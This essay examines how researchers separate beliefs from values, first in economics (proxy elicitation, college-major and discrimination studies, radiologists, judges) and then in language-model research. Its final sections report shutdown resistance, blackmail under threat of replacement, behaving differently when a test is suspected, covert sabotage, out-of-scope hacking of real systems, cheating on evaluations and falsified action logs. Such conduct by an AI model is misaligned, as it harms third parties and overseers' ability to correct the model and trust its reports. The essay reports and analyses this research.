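A researcher who cannot find someone's exact belief may still be able to tell whether the reported belief is too high or too low. Tsakas proposes adding one question that uses an action the researcher can take and that everyone agrees would make the event more likely.

In the earlier case, a Democratic supporter gives their candidate a 50% chance of winning but reports 2/3, because a prize would be worth 2 to them after a win and 1 after a defeat. The researcher rewards the report with chances of winning that prize, then offers the supporter a choice between two coin tosses. In the "risky" toss, heads brings both the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, and tails brings neither. In the "hedging" toss, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation.

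If the donation would raise the candidate's chance to 60%, the prize is worth 1.6 with the donation and 1.5 without it, so the supporter prefers to get the prize and the donation together and chooses the risky toss. The donation has a probability of one half in either toss, so how much the supporter likes it doesn't affect the choice. Someone who would value the prize equally whether the candidate wins or loses would be indifferent between the tosses, and would have reported the candidate's chance accurately. Someone who would value the prize more after a defeat would choose the hedging toss, and would have reported too low a chance.

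The test needs only one extra observation, but it gives the direction of the error, not its size. It may also be hard to use in practice, because a donation that raised the chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points would change the value of the prize from 1.5 to 1.501, and few real participants would notice the difference.

### Asking about something else

Economists have tried several kinds of extra data to recover the belief itself. Karni (1999) and Jaffray and Karni (1999) proposed mechanisms whose estimates approach the actual belief as the payments grow without limit, so the payments have to be either ruinously large or hypothetical. Lu (2019) uses many separate decisions that follow different signals. Tsakas notes that Lu's method suits hiring, lending and medical advice but not a single event such as one man's recovery.

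His own method asks about a *proxy*, an uncertain fact that is related to the event of interest but that the person has no separate reason to care about. He explains it with a new version of Aumann's example of the paralysed man and his wife. The researcher sees that the wife is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. If she bought it, she would end up $90,000 better off if he stayed paralysed and $10,000 worse off if he recovered. If a dollar were worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference would mean that she thought he had a 90% chance of recovering.

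Now suppose the husband enters a trial of a drug that may help him recover. Half the participants get the drug and half get a placebo, and the wife does not know which he has received. The researcher asks her two questions:

- If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug?
- If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he had the drug?

A scoring rule determines her payment for each answer, but the researcher pays for the answer about recovery only if he recovers, and for the other only if he does not. She answers 80% and 40%. Let *q* be the probability she gives to recovery now that he is in the trial. Since she knows that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug, her answers must average to that figure:

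0.8*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.5

This gives *q* = 0.25, and the rest of her beliefs follow.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

If he had the placebo, she thinks his chance of recovery is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. A placebo changes nothing, so she would have believed the same without the trial. Weighted by her real beliefs, the possible gain from the insurance is 0.9 × $90,000 = $81,000 and the possible loss is 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000. She can be indifferent only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when her husband is well. That is hard to believe of a real person, and the numbers are only an illustration, but they show how far a bet can mislead. If she had been asked directly about recovery under a quadratic scoring rule, she would have reported a 90% chance.

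The questions about the drug avoid this distortion because her answer about recovery earns money only if her husband has recovered. The relevant comparison is therefore between recovery with the drug and recovery with the placebo. If she doesn't care which treatment he had once he is well, a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, and she does best by reporting what she believes.

### What the proxy method assumes

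This indifference is the main extra assumption, and it cannot be confirmed from her choices. Suppose the drug has lasting side effects, so that a dollar is worth half as much to her after recovery with the drug as after recovery with the placebo. Her belief is still 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, but she now does best by reporting odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. The same calculation would then put his chance of recovery at 25% instead of 10%.

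The method also needs a case where the proxy carries no information, such as the placebo. If the husband knows he is in a trial, hope alone might affect his health, and the placebo group would no longer show what the wife believed before. Tsakas suggests switching to another proxy in such cases, such as a gene known to be related to recovery that half of all men carry. Her belief before learning whether her husband has the gene is then *q*, so the same two answers would imply 25%. The researcher must know which kind of proxy was used before interpreting the answers.

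Finally, the wife must accept the announced 50%, and she must think the proxy is related to recovery. Researchers can check the second condition from her answers, which would be equal if she thought the two were unrelated. Tsakas compares the approach to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers also replace an assumption they cannot defend with one about a carefully chosen variable, and common sense may support the new assumption.

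If there is no natural proxy, the researcher can construct one from advice of uncertain quality. Suppose Doctors A and D each see a note predicting that their patient is ill. They know there is a 50% chance that a specialist wrote the note and a 50% chance that the writer was guessing at random. Both think a specialist's prediction would have a likelihood ratio of 4.

| | Doctor A | Doctor D |
|---|---|---|
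| Probability of illness before the note | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability of illness if a specialist wrote it | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a specialist wrote it, if the patient is ill | 61.5% | 71.4% |
| Chance that a specialist wrote it, if the patient is well | 28.6% | 38.5% |

The researcher sees only the last two rows and does not need to know how much the doctors trust specialists. Repeating the wife's calculation gives 0.5 for Doctor A and 0.2 for Doctor D. Their choices alone showed only that both have a product of 2. Combined with the calculated values, this means the stake ratios must be 2 and 8. Rescaling could undo this result only by making a doctor care who wrote the note.

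Small errors in the answers can shift the estimate a lot, though. If Doctor A had said 65% instead of 61.5%, the method would have put the doctor's belief at 0.41. The problem gets worse as the proxy gets weaker. If a specialist's prediction had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, an error of the same size would move the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.26.

Conditional questions are also difficult. Tsakas lists several practical problems that he leaves aside, such as people's mistakes in updating their beliefs, their trouble reasoning about hypothetical cases, and the confusion that a detailed explanation of the payments can cause. His paper is purely theoretical. In an earlier version, he suggests that researchers could measure people's updating mistakes separately and correct for them, which would take even more data.

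### Studies that ask people what they expect

Many applied studies take people's stated expectations as their beliefs and combine them with choices to estimate values. Delavande (2008), in *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, combined women's stated probabilities of becoming pregnant with their choice of contraceptive. According to Tsakas, this makes it possible to estimate how much the women minded pregnancy and to predict how they would respond to a change in policy. He objects that women have obvious stakes in whether they become pregnant, so the usual methods may not measure their beliefs accurately. Any error in the measured beliefs would then cause an offsetting error in the estimated values.

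Another difficulty with asking people only once is that those who like a subject may also be those who expect it to pay well. Suppose that expecting economics to pay twice as much as the humanities multiplies a student's odds of choosing economics by 1.5. One student expects equal pay and has no preference for either subject, so the odds are 1. Another expects economics to pay double and also enjoys it. The enjoyment multiplies the odds by a further 4, bringing them to 6. Someone who compared the two students and ignored their tastes would conclude that doubling the expected pay multiplies the odds by 6.

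Wiswall and Zafar (2015), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, dealt with this by changing what students believed. They asked undergraduates at New York University about their expected earnings and abilities in different majors and how likely they were to choose each one. They then gave them accurate information about the population and asked again. In the example, if the keen economist learns that the two subjects pay equally, the odds fall from 6 to 4. The student's enjoyment of economics cancels out of the comparison, so this change by a factor of 1.5 is the true effect of expected pay.

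They found that expected earnings and perceived ability both mattered, but differences in taste mattered most. Ignoring the link between tastes and expected earnings would have exaggerated the role of money. The method assumes that the information, like the register that gave Doctors A and D a common probability, changed students' expectations but not their tastes. That seems reasonable for facts about pay.

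The weaker point is that "taste" in such a model covers whatever affects the choice other than the beliefs the researchers measured. A student who avoids engineering because of a false idea of what engineers do would count as having a taste against it unless the survey asked about that idea. The data also came from one university and recorded what students said they would choose.

The same confusion can occur in studies of discrimination. Economists have traditionally distinguished taste-based discrimination, where an employer dislikes dealing with a group, from statistical discrimination, where the employer uses group membership to predict productivity. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that these predictions can be wrong. If two groups of workers each produce $10 an hour on average and an employer offers them $10 and $8, a researcher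 who assumes that the employer knows the averages will attribute the whole $2 gap to dislike. But the employer may believe that the second group produces only $8, or may believe it produces $9 and subtract another dollar out of dislike.

Bohren and colleagues reviewed the economic literature on discrimination and found that fewer than 7% of the papers considered inaccurate beliefs. They also ran an experiment in which participants acted as employers and set wages for people who had done a mathematics task. The experiment confirmed that a researcher who ignores false beliefs will mistake them for taste.

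They examine three remedies: varying how much employers know about each worker, asking employers what they believe about the groups, and telling them the true averages. If the employer in the example offered everyone $10 after learning the true averages, the gap came from missing information. If the gap remained, the employer might dislike the group or might be unwilling to give up a convenient belief. Asking about beliefs again after the correction helps separate these explanations if the answer is honest. But an employer who dislikes a group might well claim to think its members are less productive, because that sounds more respectable.

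### Studies that compare decisions with results

Other researchers compare decisions with what later happened instead of asking about beliefs. Ribers and Ullrich did this with antibiotic prescriptions and laboratory results. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, applied the approach to radiologists who examined chest X-rays for pneumonia in the US veterans' health system.

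Their method depends on patients reaching radiologists more or less at random, so that each radiologist sees about the same share of people with pneumonia. Suppose two radiologists each see 100 patients, 20 of whom have pneumonia. The first diagnoses 20 patients, 16 of them correctly, and misses 4 cases. The second diagnoses 30, 14 of them correctly, and misses 6. If the two were equally skilled and the second were just more anxious to avoid missing cases, the second would have missed fewer. The second diagnosed more people and still missed more cases, which is a sign of lower skill.

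Chan and colleagues found evidence of large differences in skill among radiologists, and estimated that these could explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. In their model, radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so it is safer to diagnose a patient when in doubt. Less skilled radiologists are in doubt about more patients, so they diagnose more of them. Two radiologists with the same values can therefore have different diagnosis rates, and a researcher who assumed they were equally skilled would wrongly describe the less skilled one as more cautious.

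Skill in this sense measures how much a belief varies with the truth, so a skilled radiologist's beliefs can still be wrong on average. For example, the radiologist could think pneumonia is twice as common as it is, and would then diagnose too many people. Unless the researcher measures that error or rules it out, the researcher will mistake it for a strong wish to avoid missed cases. The approach also relies on assumptions about the form of the radiologists' information. Chan and colleagues show that, under random assignment, skill and preferences "may be partially identified", meaning the data narrow the possible combinations but don't necessarily leave only one.

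*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* instead divides the variation in how often doctors order scans into differences in how much their patients would benefit and differences in the doctors' tendency to test any given patient. Separating the two matters because a doctor with sicker patients should order more scans. But the tendency to test still reflects both beliefs and values.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, looked for false beliefs in New York City judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. The judges may have any view about how bad it is to detain someone who would have behaved well. But if a judge has the same values for two types of defendant and predicts accurately, a single cutoff for the risk of failing to return to court should explain the decisions about both types. Suppose 45% of the defendants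 the judge releases from one type fail to return, while at most 36% of those the judge detains from the other would have failed to. No single cutoff can explain these decisions, because releasing the first group requires a cutoff of at least 45% and detaining the second requires one of 36% or less.

Nobody sees how detained people would have behaved if released. Random assignment also helps here, because a more lenient judge will have released most people of the same type. Suppose the lenient judge releases 95 out of 100 people and 10 of them fail to return, so between 10 and 15 of the 100 would fail if all were released. If the stricter judge releases 75 out of a similar 100 and 6 fail, the 25 detained people must include between 4 and 9 who would have failed, or 16% to 36%. The upper figure is the one used above.

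Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The figure is a minimum because a judge with false beliefs can still make decisions consistent with some cutoff. Doctor B's decisions would pass such a test if B underestimated the odds by the same factor for every patient, since a different stake ratio would explain them just as well.

The result depends on which characteristics the researcher assumes are irrelevant to the judge's values. If the first type of defendant were parents of young children, a judge might accept a higher risk to keep families together. The apparent mistake would then reflect the judge's values. Rambachan's method makes this assumption explicit, so a critic can say which characteristic should matter and repeat the test with separate cutoffs for defendants who differ in it. If every type had its own cutoff, no decision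 could count as a mistake.

### Giving one group the other's beliefs

Once researchers have estimated both beliefs and values, they can calculate how much of the difference between two groups' choices comes from each. They usually do this with a counterfactual calculation, in which they replace one group's beliefs with the other's, keep the first group's values, and attribute the resulting change in its predicted choices to belief.

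Zafar (2013), in *College Major Choice and the Gender Gap*, applied this to second-year students at Northwestern University. The students stated how likely they thought various outcomes were in each major, such as enjoying the coursework or gaining their parents' approval. Zafar used these answers and the students' choices to estimate how much weight men and women gave to each outcome, then divided the gender gap in majors into parts due to beliefs and parts due to preferences. Differences in beliefs about academic ability explained a small and statistically insignificant part of the gap. Most of it came from differences in preferences and in beliefs about enjoying the coursework.

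That last item complicates the division between beliefs and values. A woman who expects not to enjoy engineering may be wrong, in which case a good introductory course could change her mind. But if she is right, her expectation simply reflects her tastes. A survey records the same belief in both cases. Students may also adjust their answers to justify a major they have already chosen, which would make beliefs seem more important to the choice than they were.

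Even with perfect estimates, the split can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose Doctor G has Doctor B's beliefs (odds of 0.25) and Doctor C's values (a stake ratio of 0.5), which gives a product of 0.125. Doctor A's product is 2. Both doctors see a group of patients who differ in how well they tolerate the drug, and each patient's tolerance multiplies both doctors' stake ratios by some factor. The factor is above 8 for 20% of patients, above 2 for 30% and above 0.5 for 60%.

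| | Odds | Stake ratio | Product | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor G | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 20% |
| Doctor G with Doctor A's beliefs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Doctor G with Doctor A's values | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Doctor A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 60% |

The gap between the doctors is 40 percentage points. If we change Doctor G's beliefs before the values, beliefs account for 10 points and values for the other 30. If we change the values first, the figures are reversed. So beliefs explain either a quarter or three quarters of the gap, depending on the order. The order matters even more for a patient whose factor is 1. Doctor G does not treat this patient, and changing only the beliefs or only the values does not alter that decision, so whichever we change last accounts for the whole difference.

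This happens because beliefs and values are multiplied together, so the number of patients a change moves across the threshold depends on how large the product already is. Each change raises the product by a factor of 4, so on a logarithmic scale the two contributions would be equal in either order, but researchers and policymakers care about how many people get treated.

A common remedy is to average the results over both orders, which here gives beliefs and values 20 points each. The average treats the two evenly, but it does not predict the effect of any actual policy. A hospital that can correct Doctor G's beliefs but cannot change the doctor's values should expect 10 more patients in every 100 to get treatment, so it should use the calculation that changes beliefs first. Similarly, the 39% for the radiologists does not mean that the other 61% of the variation would disappear if they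 all had the same preferences.

Swapping beliefs between groups also requires knowing which beliefs go together in the same person. In *Belief Identification in Populations*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and Muniz-Langle (2026) study what a researcher can learn from anonymous data that show only how a population's beliefs are distributed. For one person who reasons consistently, probabilities for a suitable set of yes-or-no events are enough to recover the full belief. Chambers and colleagues point out that they may not be enough for a population if the researcher sees the distribution of answers separately for each event.

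For example, suppose two hospitals each have three doctors, and every doctor divides their probability among three possible illnesses, X, Y and Z. A drug helps with X and does equal harm with Y, so each doctor prescribes it if they think X is more likely than Y.

| | Probabilities of X, Y and Z | Prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | no |
| | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | no |
| | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | yes |
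| Hospital 2 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | no |
| | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | yes |
| | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | yes |

In both hospitals, one doctor gives X a probability of 0.2, another 0.3 and another 0.5, and likewise for Y and Z. An anonymous survey about one illness at a time would show no difference between the hospitals. Yet one in three doctors prescribes the drug in the first hospital, and two in three in the second. A researcher with only the survey and the prescription rates would attribute the gap to values, although all six doctors have the same values.

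## Attributing beliefs and goals to language models

Unlike with a doctor, researchers can put a language model in the same situation a thousand times, change one sentence in the prompt and see whether its behaviour changes. They can also often read the reasoning it writes before it acts. But they start out knowing less about a model's goals than a doctor's, and changing a sentence may affect both the model's beliefs and its goals.

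### Two unknowns instead of one

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes this problem in research on deception. A deception detector should raise an alarm when an AI system deliberately tries to give someone a false belief. To test a detector, researchers need examples correctly labelled as honest or deceptive. They can't label these examples without knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, because a false statement that the model believed is a mistake rather than deception.

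Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps them predict its behaviour, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps an observer work out the third. An observer can usually guess what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. Researchers disagree about what drives a language model has, or whether it has any, so they often have only its actions as evidence. Smith and colleagues accept that several attributions may predict the same behaviour and that there may be no fact about which is right.

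Beliefs are harder to tell apart from goals in conversation because a chatbot's actions are mostly statements. The best evidence that someone is lying is an action that contradicts what they claim to believe. If a chatbot asserts one thing and later asserts the opposite, an observer has no separate action to show which statement reflects its belief.

In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, then often explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter alone looks like a lie told to protect the public, but a liar would have kept quiet about the attempt. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably trying to refuse while obeying the format instruction, but they say it may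 instead have been trying to deceive the user and failed to suppress the explanation.

A behaviour that misleads people may not depend on any belief about them. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to hide its bias from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording, much as Doctor E may treat out of habit after a missed diagnosis. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow. They suggest testing this by varying what the model has reason to believe and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

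### When a prompt changes the belief

Researchers often get examples of lying by establishing what a model believes in one conversation and then giving it a reason to say something else in another. This method assumes that the belief stays the same. Smith and colleagues tested the assumption with a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which would count as a lie if it still believed it was Gemini.

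They found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim without giving it convincing contrary evidence or using prompts that resembled jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's training. The effect disappeared when they told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen or a far less plausible character. When they used prompts from MASK, an honesty test that gives models fictional roles, telling Gemini it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

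Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, so its answer was honest. The comparison with the "pretend" case supports this conclusion, because a model only obeying its system prompt should have kept up the act in both cases. But a model trying to maintain a lie would also keep to its answer under questioning, so persistence alone cannot show sincerity.

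A prompt may easily change more than a model's beliefs, unlike the register that gave Doctors A and D a common probability. The model may treat a sentence in the prompt as a fact about the world or as an instruction to play a role.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working on a set of mathematics problems. The models may have wanted to stay switched on, or they may have thought the user most wanted the problems finished.

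Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate these explanations by changing the instructions. In their setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. Along with the third problem, it received a warning that its next request would shut it down. The team counted a run as compliant only if Gemini made that request immediately. They ran each version of the instructions 1,000 times.

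| Version | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the instructions | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, and Gemini learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the 93% of runs where Gemini did not comply, it often did something other than sabotage the shutdown, such as trying to submit its answers early or save its work. In a third of these runs, Gemini considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. That share rose to 89% in the second version, which had fewer non-compliant runs.

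The last two versions are the most informative. A model that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist when it faced being wiped, and would still have had reason to resist after finishing the problems. Gemini complied every time in both versions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs with the clearer instructions. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive.

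However, a model with a weak wish to survive and a stronger wish to obey would also have complied every time. The results only limit how strong the wish to survive could be relative to the wish to obey, just as a doctor's decision not to treat only limits the stake ratio. The clearer instruction may have corrected Gemini's belief about what the user wanted, or it may have made obedience matter more to Gemini.

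Critics replied that the danger does not depend on a model valuing survival for its own sake. If shutdown would prevent a model from finishing its task, the task alone gives it a reason to resist. One of Palisade's researchers has since agreed that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism, and how often they did so depended on the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. Confusion about which instructions take priority does not easily explain this, since developers generally train models to prioritize the system prompt.

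### Assigning a goal

Researchers can also assign a model a goal, then change the goal and see how the model's behavior changes. In a 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In one version, the model also had an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, that the company was abandoning. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model.

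| Model | Threat of replacement and conflict over goals | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |

In the second version, the model read in the emails that its replacement would have exactly the same goals. Blackmail would then not advance those goals, and GPT-4.1 almost completely stopped blackmailing. Claude Opus 4 mostly continued, possibly because it valued its own survival. But in their written reasoning, some models doubted that the replacement really had the same goals, and others argued that losing the current model would harm the company. So although Anthropic had removed the conflict over goals from the scenario, the models may still have believed there was one. Anthropic suspected that self-preservation, poor reasoning and distrust of the set-up all contributed.

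Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, had Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, play 36 characters exploring grids. Each character combined one of four motivations, such as wealth or speed, with one of nine "belief systems". They tested how well other programs could identify both from the character's behaviour. The programs identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, but the belief system at most 34% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

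The "belief systems" in this experiment are moral alignments from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil". They describe what a character considers right, not what it thinks is true, so in decision theory they count as values. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of values, and its result is not evidence that beliefs are harder to infer than goals. A character that wants speed can show it at every step, whereas one that helps others may do so out of kindness or calculation.

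The labels also record only which character Llama was assigned. In one run, a "chaotic evil" character reported a prison warden's abuse to the authorities. Starace and Soule think this kind of behaviour probably reflects Llama's safety training. If so, the model's own values affected how it played the character.

### Changing beliefs by training

Researchers can also train a false belief into a model. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they write many documents about a fictional world where the belief is true, then continue training the model on them. If the training changed nothing else, the original and retrained models would differ only in belief, like Doctors A and B.

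Smith and colleagues initially hoped that the method would let them treat a model's belief as known. They changed their minds because researchers still have to check whether the belief took hold, using the same methods as for any other belief. They cite Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially if the claim is implausible. A retrained model may also treat the claim as part of a role.

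Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly in other settings, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. So if a model chooses differently after being fine-tuned to change one belief, researchers cannot assume that only that belief has changed.

If researchers also train the model to hide its belief, asking the model about it no longer works. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than what the model says about them. For example, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a particular gender but not to reveal this directly. The belief still changed how the models answered other questions, so an observer could look for it in those answers.

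### When a model thinks it is being tested

A model's belief that it is being tested can hide its values. Suppose a model could take a harmful action that serves some goal of its own. If the situation is real, the action brings a gain *G*. If it is a test, the developers notice and retrain the model, which costs it *L*. If *t* is the probability that the model gives to a test, it takes the action when

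(1 − *t*)/*t* × *G*/*L* > 1

This is the doctors' rule with different labels. If *G*/*L* is 2 and the model assigns equal probability to a test and a real situation, the product is 2, as for Doctor A, and the model takes the harmful action. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a test, the product is 0.5, as for Doctor B, and the model behaves well. A model with nothing to gain from harm behaves well in both cases. An observer who sees only situations that both models recognise as tests will see the same behaviour from both.

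Anthropic looked for this effect in its blackmail scenario. It told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and that it should first work out which. Over 500 runs, Opus 4 concluded that the situation was real in 21.4% and an evaluation in 64.8%, and it reached no conclusion in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it judged real (about 59 of 107), but in only 6.5% of those it judged to be evaluations (about 21 of 324).

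The gap is large, but Anthropic did not control which conclusion the model reached in each run, so something else may have influenced both the conclusion and the blackmail. For instance, a model already heading towards blackmail might have been more likely to conclude that the situation was real. Anthropic also warned that a model's written reasoning may not show what it believes.

The effect of adding the notice is easier to interpret, because Anthropic controlled whether it appeared. Without the notice, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in at least 86% of runs. With it, the rate was at most about 30%, even counting every run where Opus 4 reached no conclusion as blackmail. Raising the possibility of a test seems to have greatly changed what Opus 4 did, although its training was the same. The notice may have worked by changing Opus 4's belief or by making it think more carefully about being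 observed.

Anthropic reports that later Claude models have done much better in the original blackmail scenarios. A lower rate of blackmail could mean that their values have improved or that they recognise the test more often, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, counted how often newer models expressed such suspicions. They ran each of twelve models 20 times in a simulated AI laboratory, as a research agent that had objected to an experiment but failed to stop it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid this from its colleagues in 11. In 12 runs, it also wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation, more often than any other model. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 runs, and no model from another developer did so in more than 2.

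Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it expressed suspicion and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. There are too few runs to show an effect in either direction, since one more case of interference among the 8 would have made the rate higher in the runs without expressed suspicion. Lynch and colleagues note that the only model to covertly sabotage the experiment was also the most suspicious, and that both tendencies might come from recognising the scenario as a test. They chose their main examples from runs in which the model expressed no suspicion, though it may have been suspicious without writing it down.

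Models may be more likely to notice that a prompt is artificial when asked about it. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro various system prompts and asked what job the person who wrote each one probably had. Gemini very often named AI safety or machine-learning researchers for prompts from MASK, but rarely for prompts from real users. This shows that Gemini could recognise the tests, but not that it had done so before being asked.

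Suspecting that it is being tested can also lead a model with good values to do something harmful. If the model thinks a hacking target is simulated, it has no reason to expect a real victim, and breaking in may be what the exercise requires. The effect of the suspicion therefore depends partly on whether the model thinks the test measures its conduct or its skill.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's models had different beliefs about what they were doing than Anthropic's did.

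Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three Claude models in hacking exercises. Their prompts described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. At first, all three took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. They reacted differently once there were signs that the systems were real.

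| Model | What it concluded | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The system was real, in all four runs; the real company must be part of the exercise, in two of them | continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It might be on the real internet, but was in a simulation after all | continued |
| Internal research model | The target was real and had no connection to the exercise | stopped |

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. It inferred that they were trying to complete the assigned exercise, because they worked only on that exercise and, in their written reasoning, treated what they found as part of it.

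The evidence for this is strongest for the research model, which stopped when its belief changed. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic attributes this to an assumption that real systems were part of the challenge, but its account mentions such reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, Opus 4.7 may have made the same assumption without writing it down, or it may have cared more about finishing the exercise than about the company.

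Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections and partly because the date was in 2026, and it never reconsidered. This may have been an honest mistake, but it was also the conclusion that let it continue. If its wish to finish the exercise influenced this false belief, the belief does not fully excuse what it did. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had gone further than it should have, whatever it believed.

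Anthropic also warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. It was reporting on its own models and at the time was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the OpenAI incident, in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They took part because they thought it would help a shared effort to cheat on their evaluation, and because they were generally inclined to help one another.

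The agents believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had reached their answers in the intended way, but OpenAI had not included such a check. METR inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, not to find correct solutions. Its evidence included the agents' messages and written reasoning, which showed that many were already confident that their tasks were impossible.

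If the agents had known there was no such check, they could have submitted answers they had already obtained by cheating, and would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. Correcting their belief might have prevented the attack, but it would not have made them unwilling to cheat or to act outside their assignment. Anthropic's research model, in contrast, stopped once it realised its target was real.

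METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents they described as often unreliable. They also had no access to the main model involved and could not question it. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. The falsifications METR found were small, but it could not rule out others.

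### Stated reasoning as evidence

Much of the evidence about these incidents comes from a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. Smith and colleagues treat an explicit plan to deceive someone as good evidence of deception. Current models have trouble carrying out complicated plans without writing them down, so the text is often part of how they decide.

The agents that METR studied may have been especially candid in their written reasoning. They wanted to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in changing the reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer would not read it. If they expected no one to read it, they had little reason to make it misleading.

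A model's silence about its intentions is much weaker evidence. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder send investors a misleading notice about how much money they would receive. Its reasoning never mentioned that it was helping to conceal fraud, although it later read files that showed a suspicious payment. In a separate run, it recognised that the figure was misleading and refused to send the notice. So GPT-5.5 was able to notice the problem, but in the first run it might have overlooked it or decided to help anyway.

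Lynch and colleagues combine a model's written reasoning with other evidence, such as the alternatives it had and how it behaved when they changed the scenario slightly. The remedy depends on what this evidence shows. If the model overlooked the harm, it needs help to recognise it, but other safeguards are needed if it recognised the harm and proceeded.

Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect the process that led to the action. If developers penalise a model for suspicious reasoning, it may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Smith and colleagues expect written reasoning to become less reliable evidence as models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Future models might also reason in a code that people can't read, or without using words at all.

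### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model, such as whether it is being honest. It might detect a lie that the chain of thought doesn't reveal. Like economists' questions about beliefs, a probe provides evidence beyond the agent's choices.

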